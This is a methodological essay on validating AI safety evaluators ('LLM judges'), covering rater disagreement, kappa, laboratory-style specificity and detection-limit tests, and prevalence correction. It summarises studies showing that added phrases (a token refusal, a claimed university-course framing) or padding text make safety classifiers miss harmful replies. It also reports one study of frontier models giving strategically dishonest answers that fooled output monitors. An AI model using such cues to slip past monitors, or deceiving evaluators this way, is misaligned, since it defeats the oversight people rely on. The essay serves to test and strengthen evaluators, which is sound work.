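A text often has more than one reasonable label under a given policy, although the discussion so far has assumed only one. For example, if a policy bans "encouraging" self-harm, a poem that describes it tenderly could reasonably count as a violation or not. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria allow several valid interpretations, so a rater may consider more than one answer reasonable.

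Raters usually label by forced choice, which makes them pick either "harmful" or "harmless" even when they consider both reasonable. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. With two options, there are three possible sets: harmful only, harmless only, or both.

Suppose that for some borderline text, 30% of raters would accept only "harmful", 30% only "harmless", and 40% would accept both. If f is the share of that last group who pick "harmful" when forced to choose, then

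share choosing "harmful" = 0.30 + 0.40 × f

This can be anywhere from 30% to 70%, depending on a habit that has nothing to do with the text. The raters' views also can't be inferred from the result. If half the raters choose "harmful", the text might divide people into two firm camps, or many people might consider it borderline. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that even if raters never make mistakes, forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless there is an option for each set. For a yes/no question, adding "could be either" is enough.

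People and language models may also choose differently when they accept both answers, which can make the worse judge look better. Say a team has 20 texts like the one above, and raters who accept both answers always pick "harmless" when forced to choose one. The majority label for all 20 is then "harmless". If judge A flags all 20 and judge B passes all 20, B agrees with every label and A with none. But if the team's policy is to block anything that at least half of raters could reasonably call harmful, A made the right decision every time, because 70% of raters accept "harmful" for these texts.

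Guerdan and colleagues compared validation using forced choices with validation using response sets, across 11 real rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. The judges selected using forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets. The gap is typically smaller, but a team that has only forced choices can't tell how close it is to the worst case.

A case study in the earlier version compared five judges on Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The data contained only forced choices. Nobody had asked the raters who didn't choose "toxic" whether they would also have accepted it as a reasonable answer, so the researchers had to assume how many would. If none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same allow-or-block decision as the raters on 61% of comments, and Mistral Small on 6%. If 40% would have, Sonnet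 matched the raters on 42% and Mistral Small on 100%. Sonnet ranked highest on ordinary agreement in both cases. The case study shows how much the choice of judge can depend on that assumption, but it is no guide to which model to buy, because the models are old and the percentage is assumed.

In the same version's simulations, labels based on one rating per item led to a different allow-or-block decision than labels from the full population of raters for 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item helped a lot, and so did adding the missing option. One rating per item with that option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

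In those simulations, careless mistakes by raters also had a fairly small effect on which judge came out best, but a large effect on estimates of how common toxic text was. Noisy labels may therefore be good enough for choosing between two evaluators but too poor for showing that either meets a pass mark.

When raters can't agree on whether tender poems about self-harm break a company's rules, the policy's owner should often decide and write the decision down. That is cheaper than collecting dozens of ratings per item. But no policy can settle every case in advance, and asking raters for response sets is one way to find the cases it leaves open. The protocol can then specify beforehand how borderline items count for each use. For a release decision, a team might treat a text as harmful if 30% of raters accept that label, but require 70% for a filter on customers' conversations. Error rates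 on clear and borderline items should also appear separately, because missing clear harm is more serious than disagreeing about a borderline poem.

### Correcting agreement for chance

Many validation studies summarise the comparison with human labels using Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two sets of verdicts match, and p_e is the share that would match by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

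The invented evaluator agrees with the reference labels on 94.5% of outputs. It flags 13.5% of outputs, and the labels call 10% harmful. If the two were unrelated, they would both say "harmful" 0.135 × 0.10 = 1.35% of the time and both say "harmless" 0.865 × 0.90 = 77.85% of the time, so p_e is 79.2%. Then

κ = (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) = 0.153 / 0.208 ≈ 0.74

An evaluator that flags nothing agrees with the labels 90% of the time. Its expected agreement by chance is also 90%, so its kappa is 0. Kappa is useful here because it clearly separates this evaluator from one with 94.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.74, even though their agreement rates look similar.

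Kappa makes a poor pass mark, though, because it changes with the base rate of harmful outputs even when the evaluator's error rates stay the same. An evaluator with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% would have a kappa of about 0.85 if half the outputs were harmful and about 0.25 if 1% were. A developer could raise the score just by putting more harmful examples in the test set.

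Kappa also doesn't show whether an evaluator's errors are mostly missed harmful outputs or false alarms. The alternative evaluator with the same F1 score as the invented one catches 70 of the 100 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 13 harmless ones. Both evaluators have a kappa of 0.74, although the alternative misses 30 harmful outputs and the invented one misses 10. When a team trusts its reference labels, it should set pass marks for the true positive and true negative rates and treat kappa as extra information. Kappa is more useful for comparing two human labellers, because neither labeller's answers count as the truth.

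### A gap that chance doesn't explain

Norman and colleagues want kappa to be the headline figure. Their evidence comes from about 541,000 judgments by 21 models from nine providers, which they collected in March and April 2026 on three benchmarks:

- MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons between two chatbot answers, with experts' preferences as labels. The experts could call a tie.
- JudgeBench has 350 items on which one answer is objectively correct.
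- RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label about 83% of the time on average, but their average kappa was only 0.44. Every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than its raw agreement, a gap the paper attributes to chance agreement. The paper concludes that a judge with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

The arithmetic doesn't support a 39-point gap between raw agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. The paper puts chance agreement there at about one third, so 83% agreement would give a kappa of (0.83 − 0.33) / 0.67, or about 0.75, which is a gap of only 8 or 9 points. MT-Bench's evenly balanced labels also lower chance agreement, rather than raising it as the paper says. Chance agreement is 79% in the worked example because most of the outputs are harmless.

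Ties are a more likely explanation. The exact-match figure leaves out every item that the human called a tie, and the paper doesn't say whether kappa does too. If kappa also left out ties, only two answers would remain, chance agreement would be about 50%, and kappa would be about 0.66. Correcting for chance would then account for only 17 of the 39 points.

If kappa includes the ties, a fifth of the human labels are ties, and the judges never call one, then the judges would match 83% of the remaining four-fifths, or 66% of all items. Chance agreement would be 40%, and kappa would be (0.66 − 0.40) / 0.60, or about 0.44, the figure Norman and colleagues report. The tie rate is a guess, so this isn't proof. But between 22 and 30 of the 39 points need an explanation other than chance, and a mismatch over ties would explain them.

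RewardBench, which has no ties, fits this account. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 95.6% of the benchmark's labels. If the two possible answers were equally common, that would imply a kappa of about 0.91, close to the reported 0.90.

Correcting for chance is still good advice, but nobody should use the MT-Bench figures to convert agreement into kappa. A validation report should base all its measures on the same items and state how it handled ties. The same applies to safety labels of "unclear", which are easy to drop from one calculation and leave in another.

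Two other findings don't depend on the ties. One is that a judge's agreement with one kind of reference is weak evidence of its agreement with another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, where the labels are preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where they are facts. Safety evaluators have to answer both kinds of question, such as whether a joke is hateful, which is partly a matter of judgement, and whether an exploit runs, which is a matter of fact.

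Judges can also be very consistent and still be wrong. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose the first-placed answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B missed that rate by 19 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 12.5. Yet both had a reliability of about 0.99, where 1 is perfect, when they judged the same items repeatedly. A judge that relies on position can easily repeat its answers. A grader that scores one output at a time can't favor a position, but it could be just as consistently wrong about, say, harmful advice in a polite tone, and only a comparison with good labels would reveal the error.

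From these results the paper draws a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol with five steps:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure, alongside any raw agreement figure.
2. Show paired answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times, with its randomness setting at zero and no stored answers.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
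5. If reliability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

These five steps are a useful start, and more concrete than most official advice on human checks, but they aren't a validation protocol in the laboratory sense. The only pass mark is in the last step, and there is no minimum for agreement with the labels, so a judge with a kappa of 0.3 could complete all five. The steps also don't require separate figures for misses and false alarms. Norman and colleagues collected no new human labels, and a team could follow every step using benchmark labels that nobody had checked.

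## Does the evaluator respond to harm, or to something that comes with it?

Even when every label is correct, it can be unclear what an evaluator is responding to. Suppose most of the harmless outputs in a labelled set are refusals that open with "I'm sorry", and hardly any of the harmful ones do. An evaluator that passed everything containing an apology and flagged the rest would agree with the labels very well, but it would also pass a bomb recipe that began with "I'm sorry".

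### How laboratories test specificity

Under ICH guidance, a test that identifies a drug should give positive results on samples that contain the drug and negative results on samples that don't. The laboratory should also confirm that substances with a similar structure don't give a positive result. If the procedure measures how much drug a tablet contains, the laboratory can add impurities to the product and check that the result matches the one for the untouched product.

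When one procedure can't separate the target from something similar, ICH recommends combining it with another. For example, a laboratory that measures a drug by titration (seeing how much of a reagent the drug uses up) can add a separate test for impurities.

Medical laboratories have a more detailed guideline on interference, EP07, from the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). Its third edition, *Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry* (McEnroe, Dimeski and colleagues, 2018), begins with a screening study of paired samples. According to CLSI's *Clinical Laboratory Testing Interference*, the samples in each pair are identical except that one contains the suspected interferent. The difference between the two results is the interference. A dose-response experiment then varies the amount of interferent to find how much is enough to matter. The guideline puts acceptance criteria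 in the preparation stage, before either study.

EP07 mainly covers methods that produce a number, including yes/no methods that base their verdict on a number, such as a classifier with a score and a threshold. A prompted grader that only answers yes or no doesn't produce a number, but a team can still count how many of its verdicts change.

### What the samples would be for an evaluator

| Laboratory sample | Equivalent for an evaluator | Sign of a problem |
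|---|---|---|
| Sample without the target | Harmless answers on ordinary topics | The evaluator flags a cake recipe |
| Close relative of the target | Harmless answers on alarming topics | It flags advice on storing pesticides safely |
| Close relative of the target | Refusals that repeat the request | It flags "I won't explain how to build a bomb" |
| Close relative of the target | Alarming answers that are useless | It flags a recipe that can't work |
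| Spiked sample and its untouched twin | The same content with a different tone, length, format or language | The verdict changes |

The useless recipe belongs in the table only if the policy is about whether content works, because under a policy about willingness the evaluator is right to flag it.

ICH leaves the choice of closely related substances to scientific judgement. EP07 doesn't list every interferent either, though a supplement recommends test concentrations for many of them. Nothing comparable seems to exist for evaluators. A team could start its own list with its evaluator's past mistakes and patterns that recur in the outputs of the models it will grade.

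The protocol should require separate results for each kind of near miss. Otherwise, good results on easy samples, such as cake recipes, could hide poor results on others, such as the drug doses in the earlier example.

### A paired test, worked through

Take the 100 harmful outputs from the worked example, of which the evaluator flagged 90. The team makes a copy of each, adds "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" at the top, and leaves the rest alone. It then grades the copies:

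| | Flagged with apology | Passed with apology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged without apology | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Passed without apology | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

The true positive rate has fallen from 90% to 82%. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes/no results, uses only the 10 verdicts that flipped. If the apology made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 is

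p = 2 × (1 + 10) / 2¹⁰ = 22 / 1,024 ≈ 2.1%

so the apology probably does interfere. Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the 90% and 82% had come from two separate batches of 100 outputs, an ordinary comparison would give a p-value of about 10%.

A p-value doesn't show how large an effect is, so the protocol also needs a limit, such as that no change of style may lower the true positive rate by more than 5 points. Here the drop is 8 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 14, so the evaluator has not met the limit. If only 3 verdicts had flipped, all from harmful to harmless, the p-value would be 25%, but the interval would still reach about 6 points, so the team would need more examples before it could claim a pass.

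Flips can also cancel out. With 15 in each direction, McNemar's test would show no significant difference, although 30 verdicts had changed. The report should give both counts, along with how often the evaluator changes its verdict on an unaltered text. A team that tests many changes of style should correct for the number of tests. With nine independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%.

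### What happens when only the style changes?

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open classifiers on 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful. They had a language model rewrite the replies as bullet points, formal news and stories. People who hadn't seen the classifiers' verdicts then labeled the rewritten replies. Their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting seems not to have changed which replies were harmful.

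Stories caused the most trouble:

| Classifier | Harm missed: original | Harm missed: story | Harmless flagged: original | Harmless flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The first three classifiers became less likely to flag any content, harmful or not, so their accuracy fell much less than their true positive rates did. WildGuard's accuracy fell from 93% to 91%, while its misses rose sixfold.

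With only 50 harmful replies, the evidence for some of these changes is stronger than for others. The HarmBench classifier went from 6 misses to 18, and McNemar's test would give a p-value of about 2% or less, however many verdicts flipped in each direction. WildGuard went from 1 miss to 6, for which the p-value would be at least 6%. Bullet points slightly improved all four classifiers' accuracy.

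The effect of length depends on what makes the text longer. Eiras and colleagues also attacked the classifiers by appending harmless text to the replies. This was in effect a dose-response experiment, and the HarmBench classifier's false negative rate rose from 12% to 94% as they added more text. But in *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025), where judges compared answers from different models, rewording answers at greater length without changing their meaning moved no model's win rate by more than 2.5 points.

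That study covered 11 general-purpose judges from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families. Each judge compared two answers and either picked the safer one or called a tie. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with the apology almost every time, while Command R Plus nearly always called a tie. Command R tended to prefer the copy without the apology.

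Those numbers overstate the effect on ordinary comparisons, because the answers the judges compared differed in no other way. When the researchers added apologies to one model's answers and compared them with another model's, the win rate shifted by at most 15 points. A shift of that size can still make the less safe of two similar models look safer.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily better at ignoring apologies and other irrelevant features. Agreement with labels therefore doesn't establish specificity, so a protocol has to require a separate test for it.

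### Do newer judges have the same problem?

Some do, but the pattern is patchy. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, put fixed sentences before or after 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, leaving the replies themselves unchanged. They tested eight judges, one of which was a simple keyword filter. The table shows how often two of the added openings turned a correct "unsafe" verdict into "safe":

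| Judge | Token refusal, then "hypothetically" | "For an accredited university course" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general instructions | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only instructions | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The largest effects are well beyond what chance would produce. With the token refusal, 58 of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts flipped to safe and 2 flipped the other way, so its true positive rate on these replies fell from 97% to 78%. With the university preface, 34 of Llama Guard 4's verdicts flipped to safe and 1 flipped the other way, and its true positive rate fell from 92% to 81%. DeepSeek's flips are inconclusive because its verdicts on 4.8% of unaltered replies changed between runs.

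The weaknesses also depended on the type of harm. The token refusal flipped 46% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on disinformation and none on malware. But there were only 17 malware replies, so the true rate for malware could be as high as about 16%. A specificity study therefore needs enough examples of each type of harm that matters for the intended use.

Text added to refusals misled the language-model judges less often. None of the seven wrongly flagged more than 2.3% of the refusals it had previously passed, whether Zhou and colleagues added the phrase "Here is the information you asked for", a lecture about danger or a mention of weapons and explosives. But when the refusals began with that phrase, the keyword filter flagged every one it had previously passed.

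These results may not carry over to the strongest current models, because the general-purpose judges were small or mid-sized. The replies came from models two generations old, and the added sentences were handwritten. Few real answers open with a refusal and then comply in full. CLSI's *Interference Screening in Clinical Chemistry* describes a similar problem: a screening study can miss real interferents, or wrongly classify a substance as an interferent because the form tested doesn't occur naturally. CLSI therefore treats screening as a complement to studies of actual patient specimens. For an evaluator, the equivalent is to collect real outputs with and without the feature, have people label both groups, and compare the evaluator's error rates between them.

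There is less evidence on language. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, report that both the language and the style of a text can affect how consistent judges are. They found judges more reliable on overt harms such as violence than on bad financial advice. By contrast, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade answers in several forms, including Chinese. It reports that the judge had a kappa of 0.86 with human labels of harmful compliance and that its reliability was stable across forms. A team that grades several languages should probably test each one, since a good result for one judge is weak evidence about another.

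### When is a cue evidence of harm?

Some features that accompany harm are relevant to judging it. An answer about nerve agents is more likely to be dangerous than one about bread, so an evaluator that uses the topic as a clue may well make fewer mistakes overall. Some changes of style also change the harm itself, as when a fake citation makes a false medical claim more convincing.

Chemists deal with this by stating what their procedure measures. A written policy can do the same for an evaluator, and the answer may differ between policies:

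| Change to the text | Policy on usable weapons instructions | Policy on convincing medical misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a fake citation | Interference | Possible evidence of harm |
| Adding "the claims below are false" | Interference | Evidence of less harm |
| Adding "I'm sorry" | Interference | Interference |
| Retelling the text as a story | Interference if every step survives | Depends on whether readers would believe it |

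Neither policy counts the topic itself as harm. The topic can still be a useful clue, but an evaluator that relies on it will fail where the topic is common and harm is rare, such as in a medical chatbot. The protocol can let evaluators use this clue and still require a low false positive rate on harmless answers about alarming topics.

Zhou and colleagues address the objection by separating additions that only change the tone from those that make a new claim, such as the university preface. Tone-only additions to both harmful replies and refusals flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, while additions that made a new claim flipped 6.2% and 5.3%. Tone-only interference, the least disputable kind, was therefore fairly small in these judges. Zhou and colleagues call the tone-only results suggestive because they were no longer significant after correction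 for multiple tests.

A written definition settles what counts as interference, but the evaluator may not follow it. GPT-4o-mini's general instructions told it to judge content rather than tone and to treat a refusal followed by harmful detail as unsafe, but it still gave wrong verdicts. Shorter instructions to grade only the harmful content mostly solved the problem. Alloula and colleagues found a similar gap between policy and verdict when they changed the definition of harm.

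### Answers that sound harmful but are not

Useless answers are harder for an evaluator to classify than refusals, because they can look just like successful attacks. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) reported that many apparent jailbreaks (attacks that get past a model's safeguards) were hallucinations. An answer may also be about the wrong thing. In an example from *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026), a request about physical assault drew an answer about assault on the internet, which earlier evaluation methods would have counted as a success.

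Alarming language may be part of the reason. Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, found that existing judges tend to judge harm by toxic language patterns, and that attack success rates don't match how much dangerous knowledge the models have.

In *JailMeter*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test set of near misses by running attacks on GPT-4o mini, removing the outright refusals and labelling 330 of the remaining answers. They counted an answer as a success only if it was complete, clear and on topic, and only 73 answers were successes. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six evaluators on this set. Five of the six ran on the same underlying language model, so most of the differences came from their methods.

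The evaluator from JailbreakBench, which asks for a single verdict, had an accuracy of 85.5%. Its other scores imply that it found 55 of the 73 successful attacks but also counted 30 failed attacks as successes, so more than a third of the attacks it labeled successful had failed. JADES, which splits the request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each, found 67 of the successful attacks and counted 10 failed ones as successes.

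This is good evidence that grading in parts can help, but the labels suit only some uses. Half of a working recipe could count as a failed attack under the "complete" rule and still be dangerous. A team that wants to measure harm would have to relabel such answers before using the failed attacks as harmless samples.

It is also hard to know whether an alarming answer would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse questions on harmless subjects with checkable answers, such as maths. They used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals and checked the answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92% for some jailbreaks. This method produces answers that look compliant but are verifiably wrong, without anyone having to test a weapon recipe. However, an evaluator that can spot bad maths may still miss errors in chemistry.

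Models can also produce near misses. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some frontier models met harmful requests with answers that sounded harmful but contained subtle errors or were otherwise harmless in practice. These answers fooled every output-based jailbreak monitor the researchers tried.

### Confirming a verdict with a second method

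When a procedure can't discriminate well enough, ICH advises adding another. Panfilov and colleagues did something similar. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its output, and these reliably detected the deceptive answers. The researchers checked the probes on questions with verifiable outcomes. Outside evaluators often can't use probes because they lack access to the model's internals. For malware, they can instead run the code on an isolated machine, and for a chemical recipe, a specialist may be the best option.

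The second method helps most when it makes different mistakes from the evaluator. In the worked example, the evaluator flags 135 outputs, 45 of them wrongly. If a second method with the same error rates but independent errors rechecked those flags, it would confirm 81 of the 90 correct ones and only about 2 of the 45 wrong ones. The share of flags that are right would rise from 67% to 97%. But if both methods reacted to any mention of a drug dose, the second could confirm all 45 wrong flags.

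Adding more language models as judges is only a partial safeguard. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested panels of judges that decided by majority vote. The best panel, which they chose partly so that its members' biases would offset each other, was much less sensitive to irrelevant features than single judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected it.

But requiring both methods to agree also raises the number of missed harmful outputs, from 10 to 19 in the independent case. That might be acceptable for a filter on customers' conversations, but not for a release decision. For a release decision, the team should also apply the second method to outputs that the evaluator passed. A random sample of 100 from those 865 outputs would contain only about one harmful output, so the team would need a much larger sample, or one aimed at known weak spots such as stories.

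## How little harm, and how rare, can an evaluator detect?

An evaluator can miss harm because an output contains very little of it, such as one usable step in a long answer. This is the problem that a chemist's detection limit describes, the smallest amount that a method reliably finds in a sample. Harm can also be hard to measure because very few outputs contain any. Such rarity across the whole population of outputs limits how low a failure rate a team can certify, however severe each failure is.

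### The chemist's formula

ICH accepts several ways of estimating a detection limit, including this formula:

detection limit = 3.3σ / S

Here σ is the standard deviation of the method's response, which a laboratory can measure on blank samples. S is the slope of the calibration curve, the amount the response rises for each extra unit of the substance. If blank readings have a standard deviation of 2 units and each extra milligram per litre raises the reading by 10 units, the detection limit is 3.3 × 2 / 10 = 0.66 milligrams per litre.

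The 3.3 comes from adding two margins of 1.65 standard deviations. *Probit Analysis 1* (Westgard and Westgard, 2020) gives the version that clinical laboratories use. The laboratory first sets a threshold 1.65 standard deviations above the average blank reading, which only about 5% of blanks exceed. It then sets the detection limit another 1.65 standard deviations higher, so that a sample at the limit reads below the threshold only about 5% of the time.

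This works badly for a yes/no verdict, which gives no numerical reading from which to calculate a standard deviation. A prompted grader with its randomness turned down may answer "no" every time it sees the same harmless text. Then σ is zero and so is the calculated detection limit, which wrongly implies that the grader can detect any amount of harm. Westgard and Westgard describe the same problem with genetic tests for viruses, where a blank always gives a result of zero.

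A classifier's score may not rise linearly with severity. *Standard Method Performance Requirements* (2016), guidance from the testing-standards association AOAC International, treats a method as yes/no if it uses a cutoff to turn a number into a verdict and reports only the verdict. It also applies the yes/no requirements to methods that report "low", "moderate" or "high", and calls for a range of detection probabilities for each grade. A grader that scores severity from 1 to 5 probably belongs with the graded methods.

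### A curve of detection probability

For yes/no tests, AOAC International uses a curve that gives the probability of a positive result at each amount of the substance being tested for. The false positive rate is the height of the curve at zero. The true positive rate has no single value, because it depends on how much of the substance is in the sample. AOAC therefore calls terms such as "false negative" obsolete under this model. ISO's *Molecular biomarker analysis* (2019), which covers yes/no tests on food, also uses the probability of detection instead of false positives and false negatives.

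Suppose people have rated outputs for severity from 0 to 10, and an invented evaluator's verdicts follow a logistic curve with an intercept of −4 and a slope of 1:

probability of a flag = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − severity))

| Severity | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% | 99.8% |

The evaluator flags half of the outputs at severity 4 and 95% at severity 4 + ln 19, or about 6.9. Laboratories use both points as detection limits, so whoever reports a detection limit has to specify which one they mean.

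This evaluator's true positive rate is 98% if every harmful output in the test set has a severity of 8, but 73% if they all have a severity of 5. Two developers could correctly publish these different figures for the same evaluator. A true positive rate therefore means little without a description of how severe the harmful examples were.

Pass marks can be set on the curve too. LaBudde and Harnly (2012), in *Probability of Identification*, explain how to do this for tests that check whether a dietary supplement's plant ingredient is the right one. They treat the test as a black box, which suits language models. The laboratory makes two mixtures, one with just enough of the right plant to be acceptable and one with slightly too little. To pass, the test must be shown, with 95% confidence, to accept the first mixture and reject the second at specified minimum rates.

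For an evaluator, the policy's owner could choose the mildest kind of text that the evaluator must flag and the most alarming kind that it must let through. Suppose these have severities of 6 and 2, and the protocol requires the evaluator to flag at least 90% of texts at severity 6 and at most 10% at severity 2. The invented evaluator narrowly fails both tests, at 88% and 12%. The protocol sets no pass mark for texts between these severities, which seems reasonable because people will often disagree about them too.

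### Making samples of known severity

Nobody can dilute a text as a chemist dilutes a solution, but a team can vary some things that it can count or rank:

- **Partial harm.** Start with a complete set of harmful instructions and remove steps one at a time.
- **Buried harm.** Put the same harmful passage into longer and longer harmless texts.
- **Mild harm.** Ask several people to rank texts by severity.

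Each of these gives its own curve, and an evaluator may do well on one and badly on another. Eiras and colleagues produced part of a curve for buried harm by padding harmful replies with harmless text.

Severity rankings give only an order, so the numbers on the scale are somewhat arbitrary. Stretching the top half of the scale would change the shape of the curve but not which texts the evaluator catches 95% of the time. A report should include examples of texts near the detection limit, since readers who haven't seen the scale can't interpret a number like "6.9".

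The team also needs many different texts at each level. LaBudde and Harnly note that repeated measurements of one plant sample reflect only the instrument's variation, while measurements of many samples also reflect the natural variation between plants. Grading one text 100 times shows little more than how consistent the evaluator is on that text. LaBudde and Harnly also say that percentages are inappropriate when experts hand-pick the samples with no random selection. The team can therefore use a set of favourite hard cases to find weaknesses, but not to establish a detection rate.

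The choice of levels matters too. CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (EP17) is the main guideline on this for medical laboratories. According to Westgard and Westgard, it recommends at least three levels with detection rates between 10% and 90%, one level close to 95%, and one outside the range from 5% to 95%. Severities of 2, 4, 6, 7 and 9 would meet this recommendation for the invented evaluator. A real team wouldn't know the curve beforehand, so it would need a small pilot study to find the right levels. The number of texts per level depends on the pass mark. For example, AOAC International's table requires 60 detections out of 60, or 95 out of 96, to show a rate of at least 95%.

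Even in laboratories, the resulting limits are rough. Westgard and Westgard refitted published data on a COVID-19 test and got a limit of 0.010 units with all five data points and 0.006 without the lowest one, compared with the published limit of 0.005. In a hypothetical example from AOAC International (2005), with ten samples at each of four levels, the 95% interval for the 50% detection point runs from 0.53 to 3.03, nearly a sixfold range. An evaluator's limit would probably be even less certain, because the severity ratings also contain errors.

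All this assumes that the detection rate generally rises with the amount of what is being measured. This is a safe assumption for most chemicals, but an evaluator that reacts to angry language might catch a crude threat and miss a calm, accurate and much more dangerous set of instructions. The team should therefore plot the observed detection rates against severity before fitting a curve. If the rates fall as severity rises, the evaluator has a specificity problem that a single detection limit would hide.

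### Harm in long transcripts

Evaluators increasingly have to grade AI agents, whose transcripts can run to many turns. *Catching One in Five* (June 2026) studied a language-model judge on agents that handle customers' transactions over several turns, and found that the judge caught only about 20% of the known defect patterns. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. These were defects in a commercial product and not necessarily harmful outputs, so the 20% figure may not apply to safety evaluators.

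Before measuring detection in transcripts, a team has to decide what counts as one detection, which could be a harmful turn, a type of fault that recurs across turns, or a transcript with any harm in it. *Catching One in Five* had a recall figure for patterns of defect but a flag rate for turns, and it warns that combining the two gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Whether an evaluator grades single turns or whole transcripts changes its error rates. Suppose it grades each turn separately and wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns. If its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in 92% of harmless 50-turn transcripts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). Grading the whole transcript at once avoids this problem, but the evaluator may then miss one harmful turn among 49 harmless ones. A protocol should require testing the evaluator on the same unit, and at the same lengths, that it will grade in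 use.

### When harm is rare, most flags are wrong

Now suppose that the evaluator's error rates are fixed and known, and only the share of harmful outputs changes. The evaluator from the original worked example catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones:

| Base rate | Share of outputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 5.85% | 15% |
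| 0.1% | 5.09% | 1.8% |
| 0% | 5% | 0% |

At a base rate of 1%, 10,000 outputs include 100 harmful ones. The evaluator flags 90 of these, along with 495 of the 9,900 harmless outputs. Its error rates are the same as before, but 85% of its flags are now wrong.

The flag rate also hardly changes as harm becomes rarer. If a developer cut a model's failure rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the share of flagged outputs would fall only from 5.85% to 5.09%. Anyone who read the flag rate as a failure rate would conclude that the model had barely improved.

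### Correcting the flag rate

If the evaluator's error rates are known, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Call the true share of harmful outputs θ and the share flagged p. TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Flags come from harmful outputs that the evaluator caught and harmless ones that it got wrong:

p = θ × TPR + (1 − θ) × FPR

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

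For the example, θ = (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) adapted it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

In practice, a team has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set, which is a set of outputs with both human labels and evaluator verdicts. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, it is

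variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where n is the number of outputs that the evaluator graded, m₀ is the number of harmless outputs in the calibration set, and m₁ is the number of harmful ones. With 10,000 graded outputs, 200 harmless calibration samples and 100 harmful ones, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is about 1.8 percentage points. The failure rate itself is only 1%, so a 95% interval would run from zero to about 4.5%.

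Nearly all of that uncertainty, about 98% of the variance, comes from the 200 harmless samples, so grading a million more outputs with the evaluator would barely reduce it. On average the evaluator wrongly flags 10 of the 200, but a team could easily see 7 or 12 by chance. The corrected rate would be 2.7% with 7 wrong flags and −0.2%, which is impossible, with 12. The team would get a rate at or below zero about three times in ten.

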